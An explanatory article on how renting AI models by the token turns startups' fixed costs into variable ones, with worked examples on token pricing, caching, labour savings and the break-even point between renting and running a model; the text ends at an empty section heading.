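# AI-as-a-service and the conversion of fixed costs into variable costs in new ventures

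## Fixed costs, variable costs and AI sold by use

AI-as-a-service is access to an artificial intelligence model that a supplier runs on its own computers and sells by use or by subscription. A business sends text, images or data to the model over the internet, without having to train a model or own the servers that run it. This changes both how much a new venture spends and when. Founders used to pay for equipment, custom software and staff before their first sale. A rented model costs little until customers start to use the product, and then the bill rises with their use. Economists call this the conversion of a fixed cost into a variable one.

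### The kinds of cost

Suppose a baker pays $3,000 a month for her shop's rent and the instalments on her oven. This is a fixed cost because, over the period considered, it stays the same whether she bakes ten loaves or ten thousand. Flour, packaging and electricity come to $1 a loaf, and these are variable costs because their total rises and falls with the number of loaves. The longer the period, the fewer costs are fixed, from almost all of them over a week to almost none over five years, once the lease has run out.

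A sunk cost is one the owner cannot recover if her bakery closes. If the oven cost $20,000 and would sell second-hand for $12,000, then $8,000 of its cost is sunk. The cost of the tiling and the shop sign is entirely sunk. Fixed and sunk costs overlap, but they are different. Rent on a monthly tenancy is fixed for the month but barely sunk, because she can give notice. Boxes printed with the bakery's name are a variable cost, but any left over are worthless if she closes, so their cost is sunk. A Macmillan textbook gives the similar example of invitations to a cancelled party. The distinction matters most for entry into a market. *Fixed Costs, Sunk Costs, Entry Barriers, and Sustainability of Monopoly* (Baumol and Willig, 1981) argued that sunk costs are barriers to entry and that fixed costs as such are not. A newcomer who can resell her equipment for what she paid risks little by entering.

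Wages fit neither class well. A quasi-fixed cost is one that a firm can change only in steps, with delay or at extra expense, and a salary is the usual example. Oi (1983), in *The Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor*, traced the idea to the economist J. M. Clark's work in 1923 and split the cost of a worker into a variable wage and a fixed outlay on recruiting and training. Suppose the baker pays her assistant $2,500 a month, and finding and training him costs another $300 a month when spread over the time she expects him to stay. She should hire him only if she expects his work to bring in at least $2,800 a month. Once she has trained him, the $300 is sunk, and she should keep him as long as his work brings in more than $2,500. Because of this gap, firms do not lay off staff as soon as sales fall.

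Oi thought recruiting and training costs mattered mainly in very large firms, and that a firm with slim chances of survival would spend little on them. In a young company, then, salaries are probably hard to adjust because of notice periods, the weeks founders spend interviewing, and the difficulty of hiring an engineer part-time.

Two short formulas carry most of the argument about renting and owning. If F is the fixed cost for a period, c the variable cost of one unit and q the number of units, then

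total cost = F + cq

average cost = F/q + c

Leaving the assistant aside, the baker's fixed costs (F) are $3,000 a month and her variable cost (c) is $1 a loaf. At 1,000 loaves a month, each loaf costs her $4.00. At 10,000, each costs $1.30, because the same rent and oven costs are spread over ten times as many loaves.

Now suppose she gives up the shop and hires space in a shared kitchen, with a membership of $300 a month and an hourly charge that brings her variable cost to $2.50 a loaf. At 1,000 loaves, her average cost falls from $4.00 to $2.80. At 10,000, it is $2.53, nearly twice what she would pay with her own oven. Converting a fixed cost into a variable one means accepting a higher c in return for a lower F. Whether that is a good trade depends on q, which a new firm does not know. The fixed cost still exists, but the owner of the kitchen bears it and recovers it from all the bakers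 who rent by the hour.

### Who supplies the model

With AI, the counterpart of the oven is a trained model and the computers that run it. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, describe a supply chain with several layers. Creators such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google design a model, assemble the data and do the training, which takes enormous amounts of computing. Inference providers operate the machines on which the trained model answers requests, a process called inference. Above them, aggregators such as OpenRouter give a customer one connection to hundreds of models and take a percentage of the spending.

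One company can fill more than one of these positions. Anthropic trains the Claude models and sells access to them, and customers can also buy access through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The creator of a closed model decides who may serve it and on what terms. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so any company with suitable hardware can sell access to it. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 inference providers in early 2025 and 90 by the end of that year, most of them serving open models.

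A venture reaches the model through an API, the interface through which its software sends requests to the supplier's model and the supplier bills for them. For example, a start-up might draft replies to customers' emails for online shops. When an email arrives, the start-up's software combines it with standing instructions and the shop's returns policy to form a prompt, then sends the prompt to the supplier with a key that identifies the start-up's account. The supplier's machines process the prompt, generate a reply piece by piece, and return it with a count of what the request consumed. The start-up's software shows the draft to the shop, and the supplier adds the charge to the start-up's bill. The model stays on the supplier's machines, and the start-up can send one request in a day or fifty thousand, up to its account's rate limit.

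### How the meter runs

Suppliers charge for text by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of one. The number of tokens in a text depends on the model. Anthropic's newer models split the same text into about 30 percent more tokens than its older ones, according to its *Pricing* page. A buyer who compares only prices per token can therefore misjudge the cost of processing a text.

The supplier counts what the customer sends (input tokens) separately from what the model writes (output tokens), and charges more for output. In November 2026 Anthropic's price for Claude Opus 5.5, a model it recommends for most everyday professional work, was $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* listed prices of $2 and $10 in September, the same five-to-one ratio. Output costs more because a model can take in a whole prompt in a single pass,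 as Demirer and colleagues explain, but has to produce its answer one step at a time.

Many current models also generate reasoning tokens, the intermediate working that comes before the answer. Demirer and colleagues rank these as the most expensive kind of token per unit, but neither Anthropic's price page nor OpenAI's *Pricing* lists a separate rate for them, and OpenAI's rate card for business users of ChatGPT has the same prices at every reasoning level. Suppliers bill reasoning tokens as output. A harder question costs more because the model writes more tokens before answering, and a customer who sees a three-line reply may have paid for several pages of reasoning.

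When many requests begin with the same long instructions, the supplier can cache the processed version and charge less for reusing it than for storing it. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store the instructions for five minutes and $0.20 per million each time a later request reads them.

At those prices, one reply from the email start-up might cost the following. The token counts are illustrative.

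| Part of the request | Tokens | Without caching | With instructions already cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and shop policies (input) | 8,000 | $0.0320 | $0.0016 |
| Customer's email and earlier messages (input) | 2,000 | $0.0080 | $0.0080 |
| Reasoning and drafted reply (output) | 500 | $0.0100 | $0.0100 |
| Total | 10,500 | $0.0500 | $0.0196 |

So a reply costs five cents, or about two with caching. At the uncached rate, ten thousand replies in a month cost $500, and the venture pays nothing for the model in a month with no customers. In the notation above, the model adds five cents to c and nothing to F.

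However, the lower figure depends on how often emails arrive. If they arrive an hour apart, the five-minute cache has expired each time, and a start-up that keeps paying to refill it spends 5.8 cents a reply, more than if it had never cached anything. A busier customer can therefore pay slightly less per reply even when the price list has no volume discount.

The choice of model changes the bill much more. With the same token counts, this request would cost about an eighth of a cent on Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, and ten cents on Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available one. Work that can wait is half price. Some extras are charged separately, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both charged $10 per thousand web searches on top of the tokens. Longer jobs cost more, but the amounts are still small. In Anthropic's worked example, an hour-long coding session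 with Opus 5.5 costs 58 cents, including eight cents for running time.

### Three ways to pay

The email start-up pays by use, the only form of pricing under which the cost of a model is fully variable. Most people instead use AI through a monthly subscription. On Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, individuals and organisations get the model through plans such as Pro, Max and Team, while developers who build products on it pay by the token. A subscription costs the same however much an employee uses it, up to the plan's limit. The firm's bill rises by a whole seat when it hires and falls only when it cancels one. That makes a subscription a quasi-fixed cost, though a small one next to a salary. The two forms have begun to overlap, since OpenAI's rate card for business users also prices some work inside ChatGPT by the token.

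The third form is committed capacity. The customer promises to pay for a set amount of computing, or to spend a set amount, for a month, a year or longer, in return for a lower price or a guaranteed speed. Cloud companies have sold this as provisioned throughput. Large customers often settle terms in private, and Anthropic, for example, negotiates volume discounts case by case. The committed payment does not depend on sales, so a start-up that commits to $5,000 a month and then loses half its customers still owes $5,000 a month. Unless it can transfer the capacity to someone else, the rest of the contract is a sunk cost. Although the start-up owns no hardware, its cost structure is much like that of a firm that does.

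Pay-by-use also has sunk costs. Money spent on tokens for a product that nobody wants can't be recovered, just like the money spent on the bakery's tiles. But the founder loses it a few cents at a time and can stop after any request.

### From time-sharing to model APIs

Renting a computer by use is an old idea. In the 1960s few firms could afford their own, and time-sharing let many people at remote terminals use one computer at once. By the mid-1960s companies such as General Electric were selling the service and charging for connection time and processing. Cheap minicomputers and then personal computers removed much of the reason to rent. Amazon revived the practice on a large scale in 2006, when it began renting storage, and then virtual servers at ten cents an hour, to anyone with a credit card. OpenAI applied the same arrangement to a trained language model when it launched an API for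 GPT-3 on 11 June 2020. The billing software company Metronome gives the early price as $60 per million tokens, many times what far better models cost now.

A firm that rented time on a mainframe, or a server from Amazon, still had to write or buy the program that did the work, and often had to employ people to do what no program could. A firm that rents an AI model gets some of the program and some of the labour along with the machine. The fixed costs it can convert into variable ones are therefore larger than the price of hardware, and harder to measure.

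Replacing fixed costs with variable ones raises three questions. The first is what changes within the firm, including which costs it sheds, up to what volume renting is cheaper, and what happens to its risks and margins. The second is how the market changes when a new firm and the established firm it is trying to displace can rent the same model at the same prices. The third is whether more people start firms because starting is cheaper, and whether those firms last.

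## Which startup costs AI services replace

Suppose two founders want to sell landlords an automatic check of their tenancy agreements for $10 each. They could train their own model, buy servers to run it and hire engineers to write the software around it. That would cost $600,000 before the first sale, and each check would then cost them $1 in electricity and card fees. Or they could rent a model through an API, which would reduce the upfront cost to $60,000 but raise the cost of each check to $4, because the supplier charges for every agreement the model processes.

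Founders who build keep $9 from each check they sell, so they need about 66,700 sales to recover their $600,000. Founders who rent keep only $6 but break even at 10,000 sales. At 30,000 sales, the builders have lost $330,000 and the renters have made $120,000. Total costs are equal at 180,000 sales, at $780,000 each, and building is cheaper beyond that. If no landlord buys, the builders lose $600,000 and the renters $60,000.

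The table splits the two upfront sums into the costs a software venture usually incurs before its first sale. The figures are invented, and another business would have a different mix.

| Upfront cost | Building | Renting | What renting does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists and data to train a model | $180,000 | $0 | Converts it into a charge per check |
| Servers | $120,000 | $0 | Converts it into a charge per check |
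| Software development | $200,000 | $25,000 | Mostly shrinks it |
| Early hires for support and administration | $60,000 | $0 | Removes or postpones some, converts the rest |
| Bought-in design and legal work | $15,000 | $10,000 | Shrinks it |
| Data rights and finding the first customers | $25,000 | $25,000 | Leaves it alone |
| Total | $600,000 | $60,000 | |

### The costs one by one

Few start-ups could have trained a model like the ones they now rent. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final training runs of the models it released. Epoch AI also estimates that training costs at the frontier have been rising 3.5-fold a year. By renting, a venture with $600,000 saves the cost of building a smaller and worse model of its own, for which it would have had to collect a few thousand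 labelled agreements and employ a machine-learning engineer. The supplier recovers its own training costs through the price of a token, so for the start-up the cost of training becomes entirely variable.

Someone still has to write the model's instructions, test its answers and connect it to the venture's other systems. The venture therefore almost always still needs a specialist, though a different one and perhaps for less time.

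Start-ups converted most of their server costs from fixed to variable before generative AI, when they began renting ordinary machines by the hour. Model APIs let them also rent the expensive chips that run large models. Renting makes this spending hard to see in economic statistics. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, describe an "asset boundary problem" in the national accounts, where cloud delivery blurs the line between investment and current spending. A firm that switches from buying servers to renting them can seem to invest less while using more computing.

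Software development is different, because paying by use does not always make a cost variable. A founder who builds her product with a coding agent pays for tokens, but her bill depends on how much software she writes, not on how many landlords sign up. Her fixed cost is much smaller, but it is still sunk. Costs become variable only where the program itself calls a model. For example, instead of paying an engineer to write rules for every kind of break clause, she sends each clause to the model and pays each time.

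Published cases tend to be the best ones, so it is hard to tell from them how low development costs can go. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a start-up that built a system for classification, compliance checks and bid pricing without hiring technical staff. In ten weeks, the start-up went from no revenue to $40,000 from four customers. It was one of 515 firms in a research programme that supplied API credits and training, so its founders did not bear the full cost of what they built.

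Founders were using AI to avoid hiring, one of their biggest early costs, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *AI may be helping more people start their own businesses*. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared US start-ups built around AI with others of the same industry and age. The AI-native firms had 25 percent fewer people. Engineers' share of staff was 13 percent larger, while the shares of entry-level workers and managers were each about 15 percent smaller. Savings are therefore likelier to come from hiring fewer entry-level workers and managers than from hiring fewer engineers. The comparison cannot rule out other differences between founders who choose to build around AI and those who don't.

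Kim and Koning attribute most of the difference to AI inside the product rather than to AI tools that help staff work faster. The two affect a venture's costs very differently. If the model reads the tenancy agreement, a charge per customer replaces work that an employee would have done. If an employee reads it with the help of an AI subscription, the firm pays both her salary and the subscription, and it gains only if she gets through enough extra work to delay the next hire.

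Even before AI, a start-up could easily stop buying design, legal and support work from outsiders. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* gives this as the reason firms replaced freelancers first, since freelancers get no severance pay and sell defined tasks such as a logo, a blog post or a code fix. Some of this work is still a fixed cost, because the founders need one logo however much they sell. Paying a freelancer for each customer question answered is a variable cost. AI reduces both costs, but the logo remains a fixed cost and customer support a variable one.

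Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used payment records from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, to measure the shift among firms that had used freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, by which time more than half of the firms had stopped using them. For each dollar they cut from freelance spending, the firms that had relied on freelancers most spent only three cents more on OpenAI and Anthropic, while the next most reliant group spent 30 cents more.

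Three cents of AI spending for each dollar cut from freelance work probably understates the cost of replacing freelancers. Stevens notes that he could not see what firms spent on engineers and computing to put the AI to work. He also sorted firms by their freelance spending in a single quarter, and a firm in the middle of a large freelance project would have spent less later with or without ChatGPT. The records cover only Ramp customers that survived. The direction of the change is believable, but a 97 percent saving is not a safe figure for a founder to budget on.

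There is less evidence about legal work than about design or code. A founder can draft terms of service with a model and pay a lawyer to correct them, which costs less than paying the lawyer to write them. In the tenancy business, she would be unwise to skip the lawyer, because a landlord could bring a claim over a missed clause.

### Costs that stay

AI services do little for a venture whose main expense is machinery, because a model cannot replace a crane or a lathe. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied more than 12 million company registrations in China and compared neighbourhoods that had produced AI patents with others in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, the neighbourhoods with AI patents gained small firms, mostly in retail, business services and online platforms, while entry into construction and manufacturing fell slightly. The lack of growth in those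 two industries is unsurprising, but the reason for the decline is less obvious. Perhaps some founders who would have opened a workshop started an online business instead.

AI services can replace only part of the cost of regulatory approval. A company that wants to sell software for reading heart scans can use AI to draft its application, but it still has to collect evidence from patients, pay the fees and wait for a decision. The wait adds to the cost if the company has staff to pay.

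Renting a model can even make data rights more expensive, because founders have to make sure that landlords allow them to send tenants' personal details to an outside supplier. If founders want the model to check agreements against a commercial database of case law, they also need a licence, which costs the same whoever owns the model.

AI cuts the cost of writing advertisements and sales emails to almost nothing, but it helps less with the harder part of finding customers, which is getting their attention. Competitors can use the same tools, and the price of a place at the top of a search page depends on what other advertisers bid. Potential customers will also read only so many sales emails.

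Someone also has to review the AI's work, and this cost grows with sales. Suppose an assistant who earns $40 an hour spends three minutes reviewing each tenancy report before it goes out. That adds $2 to the cost of every check. The renters now keep $4 from each sale instead of $6, and their break-even point rises from 10,000 checks to 15,000. The builders' own model needs the same review, so their break-even point rises from about 66,700 to about 85,700. The two total costs are still equal at 180,000 checks, because review adds the same amount to both. Founders can reduce this cost by reviewing one report in ten, if they are willing to take responsibility for errors in the rest.

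### Is it capital or labour that AI saves?

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* that generative AI and cloud computing reduce different kinds of costs. Renting servers from Amazon reduced what a start-up had to spend on fixed capital, they argue, whereas generative AI lowers "variable labor costs" throughout the firm's life. If so, a start-up that uses AI is mostly replacing one variable cost with a smaller one, rather than converting a fixed cost into a variable one.

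Other papers describe the same technology in the opposite terms. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) suggests that it may reduce "fixed entry costs" by taking over prototyping, coding, marketing and customer support. Cai and colleagues also write that "fixed costs fall", and they note that new Chinese firms in the AI neighbourhoods registered with less capital and smaller founding teams. Even founders who had started firms before chose to start smaller ones. But all three papers use headcounts, funding or registrations to infer which costs fell, and none examines start-ups' accounts.

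Gupta and colleagues make a strong case that labour is a large cost for start-ups. In their data on nearly 95,000 US start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, the average firm had about 11 employees and had raised $3.1 million from investors since its founding. Its payroll, estimated from job titles and locations, was about $1.5 million, more than twice its annual sales of $686,000. In the tenancy example, servers account for $120,000 of the $540,000 that renting saves, and most of the rest is labour. Labour is also a large part of the cost of the rented model, since Epoch AI estimated that research staff account for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model, and hardware for most of the remainder.

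The labour is still a fixed cost. An engineer who spends eight months building the tenancy checker is paid the same whether the product sells ten checks or a hundred thousand, so her pay is as fixed in relation to sales as the cost of the servers. More of the labour cost is also sunk. If the builders fail, they might sell $120,000 worth of servers for half price and reduce their loss to $540,000, but they can't recover eight months of salary, and the unfinished code of a failed company rarely sells for much.

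A firm can stop paying a salary, and most of a salary is variable by Oi's measure of fixity, the share of a worker's total cost that goes on recruiting and training. Oi (2018), in *Fixed Factors*, preferred a continuum of fixity to a split between fixed and variable. Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser (2018), in *Hiring costs and labor market tightness*, found that filling a skilled job in Switzerland costs about 16 weeks' wages. Only a fifth of that goes on the search, and the rest comes from training and from the time that the newcomer and her colleagues lose while she learns. Mühlemann and Pfeifer, in *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany*, put the German figure at a little over eight weeks. At these rates, between 7 and 13 percent of the cost of an employee who stays two years is fixed. A start-up with no training programme may well spend less.

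Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that young firms use this freedom. Start-ups whose staff did more of the kind of work that AI can do began to shrink within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, because more people left while hiring hardly changed. The effect was modest, at about 3 percent of staff for a start-up with median exposure. Its speed is slightly odd, since OpenAI did not sell API access to ChatGPT's model until March 2023, and many technology firms were cutting staff that winter for other reasons. But the result holds when the researchers exclude technology industries and firms with venture funding. If they are right about the cause, a start-up's payroll can change within three to six months of a shock, which is much faster than the firm could get out of a five-year lease but much slower than it could cut its spending on tokens.

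The answer to the dispute therefore depends on when the employee does the work. Before launch there are no sales for a salary to vary with, so the pay for building the product is a fixed cost, which AI reduces. After launch, salaries rise in steps. Say the founders hire a support assistant for $5,000 a month who can handle the questions from 2,500 checks. She costs $2 a check when she is fully busy and $20 a check in a slow month with 250 checks. A model that answers one question per check at five cents a reply would cost $125 in the busy month and $12.50 in the slow one. Here AI both converts a quasi-fixed cost into a variable one and makes it much smaller, though the founders will have to deal with the questions the model gets wrong. Gupta and colleagues are right that this post-launch saving continues as the firm grows, unlike a saving on the prototype.

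*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with the 515 start-ups in the research programme mentioned above. All the firms received API credits, access to leading models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general business practice. The first group's demand for outside investment fell by 39.5 percent relative to the second's, but its demand for labour did not change. This result fits poorly with the view that AI saves mainly labour.

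"Capital" in this result means investors' money, not machines. Start-ups spend much of that money on wages. The firms that saw the cases also earned 1.9 times as much revenue, which alone reduced their need for investors. Because both groups had AI, the experiment measures the value of knowing where to use it, not what either group would have spent without it. Its most useful lesson about costs is that a firm can produce more with AI without increasing its payroll.

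Payrolls can even grow after a company adopts AI. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) found in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* that the firms spending most on AI per employee had about 10 percent more staff over the two years after adopting it than similar firms that had not yet done so. These companies were already growing fast. Still, a founder who saves one salary often has other work that needs doing.

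### First-year payrolls and founders' answers

If AI replaces early hires, new firms should have smaller teams in their first year. Gusto, a US payroll company with more than 500,000 small and medium-sized business customers, looked for this in its customers' records. Its study, *Leaner Startups, More Founders* (Bowen, 2026), compared firms founded in 2024 with firms founded in 2023 in two sectors where AI is especially useful: information, which includes software and media, and professional services, such as law and accounting. Twelve months after founding, the 2024 firms had about 6 percent fewer employees. The gap was roughly 16 percent in the San Francisco Bay Area and about 10 percent in other technology hubs. Team sizes had not meaningfully changed outside the hubs, and Bowen found no significant difference in other industries.

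In a team of five, 6 percent is less than a third of a person. The figure may be this small because many firms had not yet changed anything, or because AI at that time could do only part of a job. Gusto's records also miss the extreme case, since a founder who uses AI instead of hiring anyone may have no reason to buy payroll software.

The pattern is consistent with an effect of AI, because the drop is largest where people use AI most. But Bowen describes the analysis as observational, and it covers only two founding years. He argues that 6 percent is a lower bound because falling interest rates should have encouraged the later firms to hire more. That holds only if nothing else discouraged hiring in the Bay Area between 2023 and 2024.

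Founders seldom give AI as the reason for not hiring. *2026 New Business Formation* (Terrazas, 2026) reports Gusto's survey of 1,051 people who had started a business in 2025. Among those with no plans to add staff in 2026, AI ranked low as a reason, below uncertain demand and productivity gains from other technology. The survey covers all industries, including restaurants and wholesalers, so it does not contradict the payroll records for software and law firms. It suggests that for most new businesses, the cost of staff matters less than whether there will be customers.

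Sixty percent of the founders had used AI to launch, twice the share of two years earlier. Three-quarters of these users had developed business ideas with it, and about half had used it for administrative or legal tasks or to set up operations. Terrazas reports that 50 percent found the launch significantly faster or less expensive because of AI. Gusto's *A gender gap is emerging at the frontier of AI-enabled entrepreneurship* (2026) gives similar shares for women and men who had used AI, so the 50 percent probably refers to users. That would be about 30 percent of all the founders. The question also combines speed and cost, and founders were not asked to document any savings.

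Only 3 percent of respondents to Gusto's survey said they would probably not have started without AI. Gusto concluded that about 174,000 US businesses founded in 2025 very likely would not exist without it. That figure appears to extrapolate from the answers of thirty or forty people to more than five million new businesses, which would give it a wide margin of error.

The survey's funding figures are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that AI simply lowers startup costs. Of the new businesses that used AI in their regular operations, 18 percent had money from venture capital or angel investors, against 9 percent of the others. A business that needs less money to start should, other things being equal, have less reason to look for investors. But the two groups probably differed in other ways. Investors were keen on AI companies in 2025, and 46 percent of the new firms in the information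 sector had such backing. Firms with investors' money can also afford to try more tools. Outside investors had backed 13 percent of all respondents, an unusually high share for new businesses, so the founders who answered the payroll company's questionnaire are not representative of people starting firms.

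## When renting a model costs less than running one

A start-up can run a model without training one or paying a supplier by the token. It can download an open-weight model, usually for free, and run it on a machine with suitable chips. But the machine costs the same whether it is in use or idle, so whether running a model is cheaper than renting one depends mostly on how much the start-up would use the machine.

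### Why a supplier's costs are lower

Most language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are most efficient when they handle many requests at once. To generate each token, a GPU has to read the model's parameters from its memory, which takes up much of the time. Processing requests together, called batching, lets the GPU read the parameters once and generate the next token for every request in the batch. A batch of fifty takes longer than a single request, but far less than fifty times as long, so each answer costs much less. A small firm seldom has fifty requests waiting at once, whereas a large supplier nearly always does.

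A supplier also needs less spare capacity than its customers would need separately. Suppose a start-up gets an average of 10 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of 10. To cover the average plus two standard deviations, it needs capacity for 30 requests a minute, and on average it will use a third of that. Suppose a supplier serves 100 such start-ups, whose busy minutes are unrelated. Their combined average is 1,000 requests a minute, but the standard deviation is only 100, because it grows with the square root of the number of customers. By the same rule, the supplier needs capacity for 1,200 requests a minute, and on average it will use 83 percent of that.

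In practice, customers' busy times partly overlap because most offices work in the daytime. Suppliers can even out the load by serving several continents and by charging less for work that can wait until night. *Usage patterns and the economics of the public cloud* (2017) reported very little variation in demand at cloud data centres, though this was before many firms rented language models.

Large suppliers also buy more cheaply. *Above the Clouds* (Armbrust, Fox and colleagues, 2009), an early Berkeley study of cloud economics, cited estimates that very large data centres paid between a fifth and a seventh of what medium-sized ones paid for hardware, bandwidth and power. One administrator could manage more than 1,000 servers in a very large centre, against about 140 in a medium-sized one. Those figures describe ordinary servers in 2006. The discount on AI chips is probably much smaller,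 because Nvidia has had little need to offer one.

The supplier's profit margin reduces the saving from renting. If a million tokens cost the supplier $1.20 to process and it wants a gross margin of 60 percent, it charges $3. Competition was reducing such margins in 2026. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributed a plunge in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and argued that the industry's costs increasingly exceeded what it could charge. If so, some customers were renting models for less than the full cost of providing them.

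### The break-even rule

Armbrust and colleagues compared the profit from serving customers on rented machines with the profit from serving them on owned ones. Renting is at least as good when

rented user-hours × (revenue − rental cost) ≥ owned user-hours × (revenue − owned cost / utilisation)

Revenue and costs are per user-hour (one customer using the service for one hour). Dividing the cost of an owned machine by its utilisation spreads the cost of idle time over the hours in use. A machine that costs $1 an hour and is in use half the time costs $2 per hour of use.

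A firm that owns too few machines has to turn customers away, so it may serve fewer user-hours than if it rented. When the video service Animoto launched on Facebook, it went from needing 50 servers to needing 3,500 in three days, and it could not have bought and installed that many in time. If both arrangements would serve the same customers, renting is more profitable when the rental cost is below the owned cost divided by utilisation.

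A related rule uses peak demand. An owner has to buy enough capacity for the peak (P) but a renter pays only for average use (A). If renting a unit of capacity costs U times as much as owning it, renting is cheaper when U × A < P, or

U < P/A

In an example from Armbrust and colleagues, a service needs 500 servers at noon, 100 at midnight and 300 on average. An owner pays for enough servers to meet the peak, or 12,000 server-hours a day, but uses only 7,200. Renting therefore saves money unless it costs more than about 1.7 times as much per hour as owning, which is the ratio of peak to average demand. *If Clouds Are More Expensive* applies the same rule to a car that rents for $200 a day. A driver who needs a car one day in thirty has a peak-to-average ratio of 30, so renting saves money unless the daily rate is more than thirty times the daily cost of owning.

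Suppose a machine costs $20 an hour and can process 20 million tokens an hour. A million tokens cost $1 at full capacity and $10 at 10 percent of capacity. If a supplier charges $3 per million tokens, owning the machine is cheaper once utilisation passes 33 percent, or about 4.9 billion tokens a month. The start-up that drafts email replies for online shops uses 10,500 tokens a reply, so it would need about 460,000 replies a month to reach that threshold.

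Someone also has to install the model, fix it when it fails and replace it when a better one comes out. Suppose that takes one engineer, who costs $14,600 a month, or $20 for each of the month's 730 hours. Her salary is a fixed cost that changes very little with the number of machines.

| Share of capacity used | Machine alone, per million tokens | One machine and an engineer | Ten machines sharing an engineer |
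|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.00 | $2.00 | $1.10 |
| 67% | $1.50 | $3.00 | $1.65 |
| 33% | $3.00 | $6.00 | $3.30 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $20.00 | $11.00 |

With one machine, paying for the engineer doubles the break-even point to 67 percent. That is hard to reach because customers wait longer as a machine fills up. Armbrust and colleagues put the usable share of a data centre's capacity at 60 to 80 percent, and estimates of actual server use at the time were only 5 to 20 percent. With ten machines, the break-even point drops to 37 percent, but the firm needs about eleven times as much traffic as it would to justify one machine without an engineer.

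### The comparison at 2026 prices

The invented $20 is close to the cost of renting eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia GPU, for an hour. In mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour per chip, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while the median advertised price was $3.53. At those prices, eight chips cost about $22 or $28 an hour. A founder who rents them buys no hardware, but she pays by the hour rather than by the token, so she still pays for idle time. She can switch the machine off at night if her customers don't mind waiting until morning.

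The average price per million tokens for a closed model depends on the mix of input and output. The email start-up sends 10,000 tokens for every 500 it gets back, which without caching costs $4.76 per million tokens on Claude Opus 5.5 and $2.38 on GPT-6.1 Sol. Demirer and colleagues found that in 2025, open models hosted by another company were priced about 90 percent below closed models of similar intelligence. At the same discount from the Opus price, a hosted open model would cost about 48 cents per million tokens.

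The table shows how heavily the eight chips would have to be used to match each price. It leaves out the cost of the engineer and still assumes 20 million tokens an hour, a figure that varies a great deal with the model and the requests.

| Alternative | Price per million tokens | Break-even use at $2.74 a chip | Break-even use at $3.53 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.76 | 23% | 30% |
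| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.38 | 46% | 59% |
| Hosted open model (estimate) | $0.48 | 230% | 297% |

Including the engineer's cost raises the thresholds at the lower rent to 44 percent against Opus and 88 percent against GPT-6.1 Sol. Even when full, the start-up's own machine can't match the hosted open model's price. To sell at 48 cents and cover the rent on the same chips, a host would have to process 46 million tokens an hour. Large batches make throughput gains of this kind possible.

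Prices moved in favour of renting by the token during 2026. Phillips reported that token prices fell over the year while GPU rents rose. The rent for a B200, a newer Nvidia chip, without a long contract rose 28 percent between May and November, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. An increase of that size would raise the 33 percent threshold in the earlier example to 43 percent, even if the supplier kept its price at $3. The rise may not last, because servers were suddenly in surplus by late November, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described rents as falling.

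### A published estimate of the break-even point

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, worked out how soon a firm would recover the price of its own GPUs. They took nine open-weight models, estimated how many tokens each could produce on suitable chips during working hours, and priced the same tokens on five closed models. The rule was

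months to break even = price of the GPUs / (monthly API bill avoided − monthly electricity)

| Size of open model | Price of GPUs | Months to break even against GPT-5 | Months against Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $2,000 | 2.3 to 3.0 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Medium | $15,000 to $30,000 | 17.8 to 34.0 | 2.3 to 4.3 |
| Large | $60,000 to $240,000 | 34.0 to 69.3 | 4.3 to 8.7 |

The short payback period for small models is misleading for a small firm. Pan and colleagues recommend these models to businesses that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, but their calculation assumes the machine runs at full capacity. A $2,000 card recovers its price in 2.5 months, compared with paying for GPT-5, when it produces 114 million tokens a month. A firm that needs only 10 million would save about $71 a month in API fees and take more than two years to recover the price.

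The study also leaves out staff costs, which it lists as future work. Even a card running at full capacity saves only about $800 a month compared with GPT-5, and one day of an engineer's time each month, at $100 an hour, would use that up. The hardware figure covers the GPUs but not the computers around them. One of the small models also needs all 32 gigabytes of its card's memory, which leaves no room for the text it is working on.

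Closed models have become cheaper since the study by Pan and colleagues. Claude 4 Opus cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, nearly four times the price of Opus 5.5. At the newer price, the largest machine in the study would take 33 months to pay for itself instead of 8.7. But Pan and colleagues assume that the machine's 16 data-centre GPUs process only 800 tokens a second, which is slow for chips that handle requests in batches. A firm with enough traffic to fill larger batches could recover its money sooner.

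### Letting someone else run an open model

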